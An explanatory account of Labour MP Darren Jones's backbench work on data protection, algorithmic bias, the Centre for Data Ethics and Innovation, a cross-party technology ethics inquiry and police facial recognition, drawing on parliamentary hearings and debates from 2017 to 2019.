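# Darren Jones's cross-party and international work on AI and technology policy as a backbench MP

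## Who Darren Jones is and what a backbench MP could do about technology in 2017

Darren Jones is a British Labour politician and former technology lawyer who has represented Bristol North West in the House of Commons since June 2017. For his first two and a half years he was a backbencher, an MP who is neither a minister nor an official spokesperson for an opposition party, and he spent much of that time on data protection, algorithms and artificial intelligence. He questioned experts in a parliamentary inquiry into algorithms, proposed an amendment to the Data Protection Bill (new clause 17), ran a cross-party ethics inquiry with the Conservative MP Lee Rowley, and chaired the Institute of AI, an international network of legislators. Labour was in opposition throughout, so he could press ministers but not overrule them.

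### From BT to the Commons

Jones came to Parliament from the legal department of BT, the telecommunications company. According to First 100 Years' short biography *Darren Jones MP*, he handled consumer, advertising and data protection law there, and helped the company prepare to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. He also worked with European trade bodies that lobbied on EU legislation and how the UK implemented it.

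He won Bristol North West from the Conservatives at his second attempt and joined the Science and Technology Committee, which examined government policy on science, and the European Scrutiny Committee, which examined EU proposals before ministers agreed to them. Politics.co.uk's profile, *Darren Jones*, lists both memberships as ending in 2019, with a second spell on the science committee in 2020 and 2021. Other biographies list both as continuing until 2020.

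Jones also chaired Labour Digital, which began in 2014, before his election, as a network of party supporters who worked in technology. Progressive Britain's *A plan to be number one in digital* (2014) put its membership at over 300. The members wrote a report together online, *Number One in Digital*, with 82 recommendations. Most were about infrastructure and investment, such as gigabit broadband for every home and office. A few seem closer to Jones's later concerns. UKAuthority's *Electronic identity on Labour's five year plan* highlighted proposals for a Digital Ombudsman and an Independent Committee of Data Ethics, which would write a code for responsible analytics. The report made clear that none of its recommendations were official Labour policy.

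It was a small operation under Jones. He described it as "an unincorporated organisation which I run" in the official register of MPs' interests, which TheyWorkForYou's *Changes to the Register of Members' Interests* tracks edition by edition. In March 2018 he registered £19,000 from the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, a funder of political reform, most of it to pay for one part-time member of staff. The trust gave the same sum in August 2019. Jason Stockwood, a businessman, gave £4,000 in January 2019, and Zebra Technologies, which makes barcode scanners and tracking equipment, gave £10,000 that October.

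Since then, Jones has worked mostly on business and public spending. He chaired the Commons business committee from May 2020 to September 2023, joined Labour's shadow cabinet, and became a Treasury minister when the party won the July 2024 election. From September 2025 he was Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026 (Mahmood, 2026, *Andy Burnham’s cabinet*) and dismissed Jones, who has been a backbencher again since.

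### Four channels for an opposition backbencher

A select committee is a permanent cross-party group of MPs that questions witnesses and publishes reports. The Science and Technology Committee had eleven members, chaired by the Liberal Democrat Norman Lamb, and chose its own subjects. It had a formal power to send for people and documents, but that power was limited. A committee cannot order a minister to attend, though ministers do so by convention. A private citizen who refuses a summons risks being found in contempt of Parliament, which by 2017 carried no practical punishment. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook repeatedly declined to appear before another Commons committee in 2018 and suffered only bad publicity. The government must reply to a committee's report, normally within two months, but can reject every recommendation. Membership was still useful to a new MP, who could regularly question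 experts and ministers in public and contribute to reports that Conservative members also signed.

Ministers were not supposed to agree to an EU proposal in Brussels until the European Scrutiny Committee had cleared it. The committee could also send a document for debate.

A public bill committee is set up for a single bill. Its members go through the text line by line, debate amendments and new clauses, and vote. The Data Protection Bill's committee had ten Conservatives, seven Labour members and two from the Scottish National Party (SNP), according to the attendance list in Streetguide's *Data Protection Bill [Lords] (First sitting)* (2018), a copy of the official record. The Conservatives had lost their Commons majority in June 2017, but that September the government won a vote to give itself a majority on committees of this sort. That majority affected votes from the first morning, 13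 March 2018. Daniel Zeichner, a Labour member, wanted the Bill to leave more room for university research among the public-interest tasks that justify using personal data, and lost by 8 votes to 10. Stuart McDonald of the SNP wanted to remove a power for ministers to change, by order and without a new Act, the conditions for using sensitive data, and lost by 9 to 10.

The committee also had little time. The programme allowed ten sittings over two weeks for 208 clauses and 18 schedules, and the amended text is dated 23 March in UK Parliament's list of the Bill's versions, so the committee finished early. The Data Protection Bill had started in the House of Lords, and its committee went straight to the text without first hearing witnesses. Some bill committees do hear witnesses first. Hansard's *Domestic Gas and Electricity (Tariff Cap) Bill (First sitting)* (2018) shows MPs on a different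 committee questioning the heads of energy companies on the same morning. Outside groups had to make their case on the Data Protection Bill in writing, as the charity Privacy International did in *Evidence on the Data Protection Bill and proposed amendments* (2018).

An opposition member on such a committee could realistically expect little more than an answer on the record. When Liam Byrne, leading for Labour, asked whether academies (state-funded schools outside local authority control) would count as public authorities under the Bill, the minister, Margot James, confirmed that they would. Such answers have some value because courts can consult ministerial statements if an Act later proves ambiguous.

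Jones also spoke with James that morning about the age at which children can consent to data processing. She had described the GDPR as letting each country set it anywhere between 13 and 16. Jones pointed out that the age is 16 unless a country chooses a lower one, and James agreed. He then asked her only to "keep an open mind" about regulating if age checks became technically feasible and companies failed to adopt them. James said she had no doubt that the government would, and the Bill's age of 13 did not change.

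An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is much looser. Any MP or peer interested in the subject can join. The group has no official powers, so it cannot summon anyone, and the government does not have to reply to its reports. Outside organisations often run APPGs, so it is worth checking who is involved when reading a group's report. Zeichner told the bill committee that he chaired the APPG on Data Analytics and that Policy Connect, a think tank, provided its secretariat. APPGs appeal to backbenchers because they can choose the subject and timetable, and can share the chair with a member of the governing party. Jones took to the format, and Speakers for Schools' *Darren Jones*, a profile from his years as a committee chair, lists three technology groups under him, one of them on data poverty.

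The last channel is a debate in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. A backbencher applies for a slot, chooses the subject and opens the debate, and a minister must respond. The motion is only that the House "has considered" the matter. Parallel Parliament's *Darren Jones debates involving the Home Office during the 2017-2019 Parliament* gives the two rules that limit the debate's force: the minister speaks last, and nobody may call a vote. Jones used one of these debates in 2019 to discuss facial recognition.

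A member could use what he learned through one of these channels in another, as Jones did. The Data Protection Bill created an offence of re-identifying people from data stripped of names. Parallel Parliament records Jones telling the bill committee that the Science and Technology Committee had often come across the question, and that he had already raised it there with the minister and her officials. He used his own name to explain the difference between pseudonymised and anonymous data. If "Darren Jones" becomes "#365", the data is pseudonymised if somebody can still unlock the code and anonymous if nobody can. The day before the bill committee first met, he had been in Brussels with the European Scrutiny Committee to see Michel Barnier, the EU's chief Brexit negotiator, and he told his colleagues the next morning that Barnier wanted an agreement on data.

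### The law and the institutions in 2017 and 2018

Most of Jones's arguments in these years started from the GDPR, which came into force on 25 May 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable living person. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use such information. Consent is the best known, and others include a contract with the person and a task in the public interest. The GDPR bans the use of the most sensitive kinds of information, including health, ethnicity, political opinion and biometric identifiers, unless an exception applies. People can ask to see the data an organisation holds on them, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have it deleted. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

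Article 22 is the part most directly relevant to AI. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way, such as an online lender's automatic refusal of credit. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in, give their side and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must include suitable safeguards. Other articles require the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

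These rules had two weaknesses. The word "solely" means that a decision can fall outside Article 22 if a human official has real influence over it, even when it is based mostly on a machine's score. The clearest reference to a right to an explanation of a particular decision is in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation but is not binding. Lawyers were already arguing in 2017 about whether this right existed.

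As an EU regulation, the GDPR applied in the UK without an Act of Parliament, and the Data Protection Bill supplemented it. *Data Protection Bill Briefing* (2017), from the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, explained that the Bill would replace the Data Protection Act of 1998, set the UK's rules wherever the GDPR allowed national variation, and implement a separate EU directive on data in policing. The Bill also extended protection to areas outside EU law, including the intelligence services. For automated decisions authorised by law, it required the organisation to notify the person in writing and gave the person a month to ask for reconsideration or for a new decision with human involvement. Because it was built around the GDPR, the Bill was hard to read on its own. Byrne complained that the GDPR, which everyone in the committee kept mentioning, "appears nowhere in the Bill". Ministers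 introduced the Bill in the Lords on 13 September 2017, and it became law on 23 May 2018, two days before the GDPR took effect.

Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, was responsible for enforcement, and her office is independent of ministers. Under the 1998 Act she could fine an organisation no more than £500,000, so the new maximum considerably strengthened her position with large technology companies.

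Philip Hammond, the Chancellor, announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in the November 2017 Budget as a body that would study the use of data and AI, look for gaps in the rules and advise the government on changes. The Science and Technology Committee had called for a council of data ethics in 2016, before Jones joined it, so the idea already had support in Parliament. The CDEI had no legal powers, and it did not yet have a chair when the bill committee met in March 2018, so much about its role was still open for an MP to try to influence.

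Brexit also complicated the transfer of personal data from the EU to the UK. Personal data moves freely between EU countries, but a company needs a legal basis to send it outside the EU. The simplest is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. Without one, businesses rely on special contract terms and similar devices, which are a particular burden for small firms. The UK had never needed an adequacy decision as an EU member, but it would after leaving. Jones told the bill committee that 11 per cent of the world's data flows came to the UK, 70 per cent of them with the EU.

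Copying the GDPR into British law was not enough, because the Commission also considers human rights and surveillance law. Brendan O'Hara of the SNP warned that the Investigatory Powers Act, which governs interception by the intelligence agencies, might be an obstacle. Labour was worried that the government had decided not to keep the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights after Brexit, because Article 8 of the Charter protects personal data. The party proposed new clause 12, drafted with the trade association techUK, to write Article 8 into the Bill. Jones read out the first recital of the GDPR, which cites Article 8, and argued that keeping the regulation without the Charter was like building the same house without its foundations.

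James answered that the European Convention on Human Rights, which the UK was not leaving, already covered personal data, and that a new free-standing right would confuse the courts. She added that twelve countries had obtained adequacy without adopting the Charter. O'Hara objected that none of them had been leaving the EU. The clause did not become law, but the Commission still granted the UK adequacy in June 2021, giving weight to the country's continued membership of the Convention. James was therefore right that adequacy did not depend on the clause. Labour had also feared that British law would drift away from the EU's over time, and the Commission evidently thought this possible, since it set the decision to expire after four years unless renewed.

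### Declared interests

At the end of that first sitting, Jones rose on a point of order to say that he had been "remiss" in not declaring his interest before he spoke, but he did not name it then. Two of his entries in the register are relevant to a data protection bill. The first records that BT, his former employer, paid him £10,034.22 in salary and bonus, plus small allowances, in June 2017 for work during the election campaign and for a week after it. He first put the time worked since his election at 112.5 hours, then corrected it to 7. The second records a contract that was current at the time of the sitting. From 3 October 2017 he provided legal consultancy, through his own company, to Kemp Little, a London law firm that specialised in technology. When he opened the facial recognition debate in 2019, he told MPs that he still practised as a lawyer in privacy and data protection.

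Technology and consulting firms also made smaller payments. The accountancy firm PwC paid £1,992.65 for a dinner in August 2018 to discuss artificial intelligence, and Google paid £552.09 for him to attend an AI conference in Amsterdam that November.

Jones was therefore earning money, or had a contract to earn it, in the field he was helping to legislate on, and he took the same position as the industry's trade body on new clause 12. But he also wanted extra safeguards where companies make money from children's data through advertising, and regulation if they would not check ages voluntarily.

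## Questioning experts on algorithms and amending the Data Protection Bill

In autumn 2017, the Science and Technology Committee was taking evidence on algorithms in decision-making while the Data Protection Bill was still in the Lords. Jones sat on that committee and later on the bill committee, so he could question researchers in November and the regulator and the minister in January, then draw on their evidence when the Bill was debated in March. The main subjects he took from the hearings into those debates were bias, a public ethics body, and the use of personal data at home and across borders.

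### Where bias comes from

Older algorithms apply rules written by a person, such as offering a mortgage to anyone in a certain occupation with a certain income. Machine learning systems find their own rules in many examples, called training data. Jones told the witnesses on 14 November 2017 that he could see how prejudice got into written rules, but struggled to see how it got into systems that learn. "Where, if at all, does bias come in?" he asked, according to the transcript in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017). He suggested the data, the design and the learning process as possible sources.

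Louise Amoore, a Durham University professor who studies the ethics of algorithms, said it was all of them. She described how Joy Buolamwini, a black researcher at MIT, made herself a white mask because widely used facial recognition software did not recognise her face. The software had learned mainly from white faces. But Amoore thought better data would not solve the whole problem. A neural network gives some information more weight than other information, and she regarded this weighting as a kind of bias. She said that in the areas she had looked at, "you could not have an unbiased algorithm".

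Jones then asked how Parliament could update the Equality Act, which bans discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age, to stop designers from weighting a system against women in decisions on promotion or pay. Amoore replied by citing American research on algorithms that predict whether a trial will end in a prison sentence. The algorithms learned proxies for race, such as postcodes and past patterns of crime, even when race was removed from the input.

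Nick Jennings, a professor of artificial intelligence at Imperial College London, disagreed with her. He said a learning algorithm is built to maximise whatever its designer rewards and is "not inherently biased toward anything". He attributed biased decisions to biased data and poor training, which he thought were common because researchers were still working out how to train these systems well.

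Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science, noted that the witnesses were using the word "bias" in different ways, and much of the disagreement seems to be about words. Amoore meant any weighting, while Jennings meant the learning procedure before it has seen any data. Both accepted that a trained system can discriminate. They differed more on how to fix this, since Jennings's account implies that good training would largely solve the problem. The research on proxies suggests that this is harder than it sounds, because removing race is probably the first thing a conscientious designer would try. Weller added an example of discrimination that requires no prejudice. A bank that wants to be 98% sure of repayment may reject a reliable customer from a small minority because it has too few records of similar people to be that sure.

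Jones also asked whether algorithms could be regulated in the way he knew from the energy and telecoms industries, where regulators such as Ofgem and Ofcom set rules, demand explanations and force changes. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society liked the idea because a regulator can monitor results without understanding the inside of the system. Jennings also preferred existing regulators, since a separate algorithm regulator would constantly have to consult the one for energy or finance. Amoore objected that algorithms move between sectors. She knew of one designed to detect casino fraud that was later used to identify people likely to commit crimes. Sector regulators can handle most of this if somebody keeps an overview, and Weller wanted an advisory body to do that.

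### Labour's equality clauses

Labour brought five new clauses on algorithms to the bill committee on 22 March 2018. Liam Byrne, who moved them, credited the Future of Work Commission, which had examined automated decisions in the workplace. According to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [Lords] (Eighth sitting) Debate* (2018), new clauses 7 and 8 would have applied the Equality Act expressly to algorithms used in services and employment. The other three would have given workers a right to fair treatment by an algorithm, required employers to assess its impact, and entitled workers to a written explanation within 14 days, with a right to complain to an employment tribunal. The clauses covered decisions that an algorithm only supported, so they went further than Article 22 of the GDPR.

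Jones spoke in support of the clauses. He said people were nervous about making algorithms completely transparent because the code is commercially sensitive. He thought the clauses avoided this problem by putting the obligation on "the human beings who produce the algorithms". According to Parallel Parliament, he wanted those people to have a legal duty to understand how their coding and choice of data would affect equality, so that the algorithms did not produce biased results.

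The clauses instead put the duties on employers and their agents, who mostly use software written by others. This was arguably the better choice. Jennings had told the Science and Technology Committee that the original developer might be a researcher who had put a general-purpose algorithm online for free, and that the organisation that trains and uses it should be responsible.

Jones's version also does not fully address the problem Amoore had described in answer to him in November. A programmer can write no rule about race, enter no data about race, and still produce a system that discriminates by postcode. An employer could think carefully about inputs and easily miss this. Testing the results is more likely to reveal it, and new clause 10 did require employers to "test for potential discrimination or other bias". To do that properly, an employer has to know the applicants' ethnicity,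 which many employers do not record. Even an employer that found a proxy for race would not necessarily have to remove it, because the Equality Act allows a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage if the employer can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Victoria Atkins, a Home Office minister, replied that the law already covered the problem. If an algorithm rejected applicants because their names suggested a particular ethnicity, the employer would be liable for race discrimination even if nobody had intended it. She thought new clauses 9 to 11 would add a separate regulatory structure for computer-assisted decisions on top of employment and data protection law. Byrne asked how many prosecutions there had been over discriminatory targeting of job advertisements. Atkins did not have the number and promised to write to him. Byrne called her account "Panglossian"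 but withdrew the clauses without a vote. None of them became law.

Atkins was right about liability, but a rejected applicant also needs evidence. Two months earlier, Norman Lamb, the Science and Technology Committee's chair, had asked whether the explanations required by the GDPR would reveal indirect bias, for example through postcodes. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Andrew Elliot, the official in charge of the Bill, was not sure that they would, and said that the organisation itself might not have noticed the bias in its data. A duty to test for bias would have addressed this problem, which the minister's reply left unresolved.

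### A public body for data ethics

The same hearing, on 23 January 2018, dealt with the planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, welcomed it but wanted "a deliberative body, not an adjudicative body", because companies would not know whose decisions to follow if it also made rulings. She saw it leading public debate on questions beyond her own powers, such as wider uses of NHS data. Margot James, the digital minister, agreed. She said the CDEI had £9 million for at least three years and would begin as a committee inside her department, and that the government aimed to establish it by Act of Parliament over the next two years.

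Jones tried to get that basis immediately with new clause 17, which required the Secretary of State to appoint an independent Personal Data Ethics Advisory Board. The board would monitor new uses of personal data and their effect on people's rights, make trade-offs transparent, collect good practice and improve the skills of the public and organisations. It would also write an ethics code with the Information Commissioner. The code had to include a duty of care towards the people whose data an organisation holds, and guidance on reducing inequalities and protecting human rights. An organisation that did not follow the code would face a fine set by the Commissioner. The board would report every year to the Secretary of State, who had to lay the report before Parliament.

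His main worry was what he called "drift". The Chancellor had said the CDEI would "lay the foundations for AI adoption", and its job advertisements included the aim of making the UK the best place in the world for AI businesses. Jones supported both aims but did not think either put ethics at the centre. He wanted the law to act as an "anchor". He also feared that a future minister might not want the CDEI's advice, or that the Treasury might stop paying for it. He accepted that a later Parliament could repeal the clause.

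James's reply, which Hansard's *Data Protection Bill [Lords] (Seventh sitting)* (2018) gives in full, was friendly. She agreed that the public debate was needed but said the CDEI would also cover non-personal data, which the clause left out. She quoted Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, who had admitted in January that nobody had found wording broad enough for such a board. She also argued that the code would make the Commissioner a regulator on a much larger scale. This criticism was fair, because although Jones said the board's role was to "understand, educate and inform", his clause attached fines to a code of ethics and made Denham's office impose them. Denham had already told him that leading the ethical debate was not her job. James's further claim, that the code would overlap with the Electoral Commission's work, is harder to follow, because the clause did not mention elections.

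She invited Jones to contribute to a consultation that summer. He would almost certainly have lost a vote on the clause. Having just announced a cross-party commission on technology ethics, he withdrew it "in return for the Minister's warm words of co-operation".

Roger Taylor, the CDEI's first chair, appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 5 February 2019. The CDEI was still an advisory committee in the digital department, with £2.5 million for the year, and Taylor hoped for legislation early in 2020. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2019), he agreed that a statutory footing was right in principle but said it would not make "the blindest bit of difference" in practice, because his board would act independently anyway.

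Jones told Taylor that he had tried to put the CDEI on a statutory footing "but failed miserably". He asked what powers it would have if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to co-operate. Taylor replied that it had none, apart from the power to say publicly that the department had refused. Jones also said that academics reviewing a police force's predictive software for ethical problems had received a document with almost everything blacked out, because the suppliers considered their algorithms commercially sensitive. Taylor agreed that the CDEI would have to work with regulators that could demand the information. He thought it should show that the voluntary model worked before asking for powers of its own.

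The government never legislated to give the CDEI a statutory basis. The CDEI still did serious work on ethics without one, publishing a substantial review of bias in algorithmic decision-making in November 2020 and helping to write the government's standard for disclosing its own algorithms. But the government closed the CDEI's advisory board in September 2023, and in February 2024 the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Jones had worried in 2018 that a body without a legal basis would drift towards promoting adoption. A statute might not have prevented these changes, but ministers would have needed Parliament's agreement to abolish a board that the law required.

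### Consent, health data and pupil records

Jones had asked Denham in January whether patients' data could move from research into treatment. His question came from a case in which the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google DeepMind, an AI company, the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. Denham had ruled in 2017 that this broke data protection law. She told Jones that the legal basis was clear for direct care but not for the testing stage before it. He asked about "broad consent", in which patients agree to the use of their data for general health purposes and an ethics board decides on particular uses. Denham thought Parliament should make that choice after a proper public consultation.

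She was blunter about privacy policies: "I think the system is broken." Even her expert staff clicked "agree" without reading them. She preferred short notices when an app wants something, such as the user's location, with more detail for anyone interested. Jones told the bill committee that at BT he had merged five or six long sets of terms and conditions, found that this was still not good enough, and commissioned a YouTube star to explain them in a video.

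He also asked which decisions have a "significant effect", since the GDPR's protections against automated decisions depend on that phrase. Denham listed decisions on criminal justice, loans, housing and healthcare, and referred him to guidance from European regulators. Sandra Wachter, a lawyer at the Oxford Internet Institute, had told him in November that the effect depends on the person, because a refused loan matters less to somebody who is well off. Wachter's answer is probably closer to the law, but it is difficult for a company to apply. Pavel Klimov of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, pointed out that a company can only know that a betting advertisement will harm a particular person if it has already profiled them.

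Jones thought the public should also share in the money made from its data. He asked James whether the government knew what NHS data was worth, and she said she believed an Oxford hospital trust had negotiated a stake in a company in return for access. At the bill committee he supported Labour's proposed bill of data rights and argued that people should own their data as they own their houses and clothes. He said people from poorer families may not inherit land, but they create data every day. He did not explain how ownership would work when data concerns several people, as genetic data does. Labour withdrew this proposal too.

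Jones had meanwhile found through written parliamentary questions that the government gave commercial organisations, including *The Daily Telegraph*, access to the national pupil database, which holds the school records of children in England. He raised this on 22 March during a debate on a Labour proposal for a code of practice on education data, and Byrne praised him for exposing a "minor scandal". Atkins replied that schools might delay their preparations for the GDPR if they expected a new code, and that ministers could order one later. The Information Commissioner's Office audited the Department for Education in 2020, after campaigners complained about the database, and made 139 recommendations.

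### Following EU rules without a vote

At the Bill's second reading on 5 March 2018, and again on 23 October, Jones argued that Britain would have to keep following EU data rules after Brexit, without a vote on them. The European Commission can withdraw an adequacy decision if a country no longer protects data adequately.

Denham had already given him some support for this. Drawing on her time as a regulator in Canada, which has an adequacy decision, she told him that Canada was "not horrendously influential" in the EU. Her office would lose its part in European decisions and have less influence, though it could still make agreements with individual countries. When Jones asked whether Britain would have to comply with guidance from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU regulators, she said that British law had to be "essentially equivalent", not an exact copy. The government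 was already taking the Commission's views into account before Brexit. One of its main objections to Labour's bill of data rights was concern about how the Commission would react.

Britain lost its seat on the European Data Protection Board when it left the EU in January 2020. The European Commission extended its 2021 adequacy decision to December 2025 while Parliament finished the Data (Use and Access) Act. That Act, passed under a Labour government in which Jones was a minister, relaxed the ban on solely automated decisions. Organisations can now make such decisions on most legal grounds, but people can still ask for human intervention and contest the result, and stricter limits apply to sensitive data. The Commission still renewed the adequacy decision in December 2025, for six years. Jones was right that Britain would have no vote, but it has had more room to change its rules than his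 argument suggested. It still has to consider the Commission's reaction each time it changes them.

### The committee's report

The Science and Technology Committee published its joint report, *Algorithms in decision-making*, on 23 May 2018, too late to influence the Data Protection Bill, which became law that day. The committee asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to make bias an early priority and to review, with the Information Commissioner, how well each sector's regulator was overseeing algorithms. It wanted transparency to be the default for algorithms that affect the public, and asked the government to consider letting people challenge all significant decisions made with them. It also recommended that the government publish a list of the important algorithms used by central departments, appoint a minister to oversee them, and get better value from public data in deals with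 private companies.

The government acted first on bias. The October 2018 Budget funded named projects for the CDEI, and in 2019 Taylor told the committee that he had made a review of bias a priority, as he believed the committee had recommended. The government took much longer to act on transparency, publishing a standard format for describing public-sector algorithms in November 2021 and not making it compulsory for central departments until 2024. The committee had also wanted the law establishing the CDEI to require annual reports to Parliament, but Parliament never passed such a law.

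## The cross-party ethics inquiry, facial recognition and the case made to the public

Jones announced the cross-party commission on technology ethics on 22 March 2018, the day he withdrew new clause 17. Five days earlier, newspapers had reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Chair Board Advising UK Parliament Commission on Technology Ethics* (2018) quotes Jones calling the market in personal data "a wild west with no property ownership".

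### One project with two names

Biographies of Jones mention both a Parliamentary Commission on Technology Ethics and the Data and Technology Ethics Inquiry, which seem to be two names for largely the same work. The commission came first. Rowley wrote in spring 2018 that he and Jones were co-chairing it with help from Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of information, and BCS, the professional body for computing. Floridi was to chair an advisory board. According to Exeter College's *Professor Luciano Floridi to chair board advising UK Parliamentary Commission* (2018), Jones planned to consult industry, consumer groups and trade unions before making any recommendations.

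Despite its official-sounding name, the commission was set up by Jones and Rowley themselves and could not summon anybody, unlike the commissions with formal powers that Parliament occasionally sets up, such as the one on banking standards in 2012. At a July 2019 event held by PICTFOR, an APPG on the internet and technology that he co-chaired, Jones explained how the commission had become an inquiry. He said that he and Rowley had begun with a PICTFOR event and then formed a partnership with the APPG on Data Analytics (PICTFOR, 2019). The partnership let them use the staff of Policy Connect, which ran the Data Analytics group.

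Policy Connect traced the inquiry to the APPG's planning in July 2018 and did not mention the commission in its press pack. But Jones and Rowley still called themselves co-chairs of the commission a year later, after the inquiry had reported. The inquiry was probably the commission's main piece of work, carried out through the existing APPG.

### Who ran the inquiry and who gave evidence

The steering group first met formally in November 2018. Policy Connect (2019) lists eight members: Jones, Rowley, Floridi, Marina Jirotka (an Oxford professor of human-centred computing), Policy Connect's chief executive Jonathan Shaw, and one person each from the consulting and accountancy firm Deloitte, the accountancy body ACCA, and Jisc, which runs the computer network for British universities and colleges. Deloitte and Jisc were also the inquiry's two supporters, but the press pack does not list the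 sums they contributed.

The inquiry received 30 written submissions and held four roundtables in Parliament, on education, autonomous vehicles, healthcare and policing. At each roundtable, a speaker introduced the subject, the guests discussed it, and the steering group then reviewed what it had heard. Two Policy Connect staff, Jack Tindale and Oona Muirhead, wrote the report.

Critics of government data use attended these meetings. Jen Persson of Defend Digital Me, which campaigns on children's data, attended the same session as the Department for Education's chief data officer, whose department ran the pupil database Jones had been asking about. Liberty, a civil liberties group, came to the policing session, and medConfidential, which campaigns on medical privacy, came to the one on health. The policing session had 13 guests, including academics, a software supplier and someone from the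 police complaints body, but nobody from a police force. Deloitte sent staff to all four sessions. It sells advice on managing risk, including risks from analytics, so it stood to gain if public bodies had to assess the ethics of their systems. That interest is relevant to how independent the inquiry was, though it does not make the recommendations wrong.

### What the inquiry recommended

More than a hundred people came to the launch of *Trust, Transparency and Technology* in the Commons on 21 May 2019. The paper's nine recommendations mostly concerned public services, including those that private companies provide with taxpayers' money. The inquiry called on providers of these services to treat ethics as part of their "licence to operate", and to ask for the public's views while still designing them.

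The most important proposal for individuals was a "right to explanation", which would have required anyone delivering public services to give people easily understood information about the factors behind an algorithm's decision about them. This would have been considerably stronger than the GDPR's non-binding recital, though only for public services. The inquiry also proposed extending the transparency principles behind freedom of information law to contractors, and making someone at the top of each organisation accountable for its algorithms. Rowley told the PICTFOR event that when he worked at a bank he had noticed how hard it was to find out who had made a particular decision.

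Jones described the main idea as a single ethical framework, which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) would implement for all public bodies and their contractors. The recommendations were more cautious. Each government department was to check that its arrangements gave bodies such as NHS trusts and police forces a coherent set of ethical rules, which existing regulators would enforce. This was more realistic, because the CDEI had no power to make anyone follow a framework. It also avoided the main weakness of new clause 17, which had left all enforcement to the Information Commissioner.

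Other proposals would have the CDEI develop a mark to show people when they were dealing with a machine, write guidance on responsible trials of facial recognition, and find a way for pedestrians to recognise a self-driving car, like the "P" plate that some new drivers display. It would also review whether the public could be assumed to consent to some uses of data for the common good. Roger Taylor, the CDEI's chair, told the PICTFOR event that clicking a button was not informed consent, and that consent was not a way to protect people from harm anyway. For example, a patient who agrees to share records still needs somebody to check what happens to the records.

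The inquiry's press pack quoted a 2018 YouGov survey for the Royal Society of Arts, which found that only 32% of people knew AI was used for decisions in general and only 9% knew about automated decisions in criminal justice. Liberty had found that at least 14 police forces were using, or planning to use, software to predict crime.

The two chairs agreed on the recommendations but emphasised different things. Jones wanted the government to show leadership and "proactively implement" technology with safety and privacy built in. Rowley said that government "may have a role to play", but that Parliament and the public should debate the difficult questions "before we start jumping in". He also told the PICTFOR event that he had not found huge ideological differences between the parties. The report asked mainly for explanations, guidance and reviews, so it was less likely to expose such differences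 than a bill that imposed fines.

The inquiry's last two recommendations were that a law establishing the CDEI should require it to submit an annual report for MPs to examine, and that Parliament should consider a new select committee on data and technology. Sue Daley of the trade association techUK welcomed the report but opposed a separate committee. In WiredGov's *APPG on Data Analytics launch new Trust, Transparency and Tech report* (2019), she argued that every committee should consider these questions as part of its normal work. She had a point, since a health committee knows more about hospitals than a technology committee would. But when every committee is responsible for a subject, they can easily all give it low priority.

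The government does not appear to have published a response. According to Policy Connect, the APPG said in a report written after September 2020 that many of its 2019 recommendations "remain to be implemented".

### The facial recognition debate

Three weeks before the launch, on 1 May 2019, Jones opened a Westminster Hall debate on facial recognition and the government's biometrics strategy. Biometrics are measurements of the body that can identify a person, such as fingerprints, DNA and the shape of a face. Jones had asked the public for comments online before the debate. Privacy International's *Our response to the Westminster Hall Debate on Facial Recognition* reproduces one of the questions, which was whether people would consent to police scanning their face in a crowd to check that they were not a criminal. Jones said most of those who commented were worried, though a minority felt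 they had nothing to hide. The people who commented were not a representative sample. Nick Hurd, the policing minister, said that surveys tended to show support for the police using such technology to catch criminals, particularly for serious crimes.

Police were using the technology in two ways. In live recognition, cameras scan people walking past, and software turns each face into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of people on a watch list. If it finds a likely match, an officer can stop the person. In the second, police take an existing picture, perhaps from CCTV, and search for the face in a database. Hurd gave an example of this second use. After a murder in a Coventry nightclub, police matched pictures that a member of the public had taken there to a man already in the national database. They found the victim's blood on his clothes, and by the time Hurd spoke he was serving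 a life sentence.

Jones's main concern was live facial recognition, because people can walk past a camera without knowing it is scanning them. South Wales Police had used it at sporting events, the Metropolitan Police at the Notting Hill Carnival and on Remembrance Sunday, and Leicestershire Police at a music festival. The forces called these trials. Louise Haigh, Labour's policing spokesperson, pointed out that the Metropolitan Police had "trialled" it at the carnival three years in a row. Jones added that the Biometrics Commissioner, who independently oversees police use of biometrics, had told the Science and Technology Committee that trials should follow rigorous scientific rules. It is hard to learn whether the technology works if each force runs its trials differently.

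The results so far were poor. Poncia's *Who do you think you are?* cites Big Brother Watch's finding that the Metropolitan Police's system had misidentified people 98% of the time. That figure is a share of the system's matches, not of all the faces it scanned. If police scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are on the watch list, and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will produce about 100 false matches and at most ten correct ones. Roughly 90% of its matches will be wrong, even though it is right about nearly everyone it scans. Because a high share of false matches is expected when few of the people scanned are wanted, the important question is how officers treat the people the system flags. The software was also more likely to misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities, and Haigh said nobody had tested the police's systems for this.

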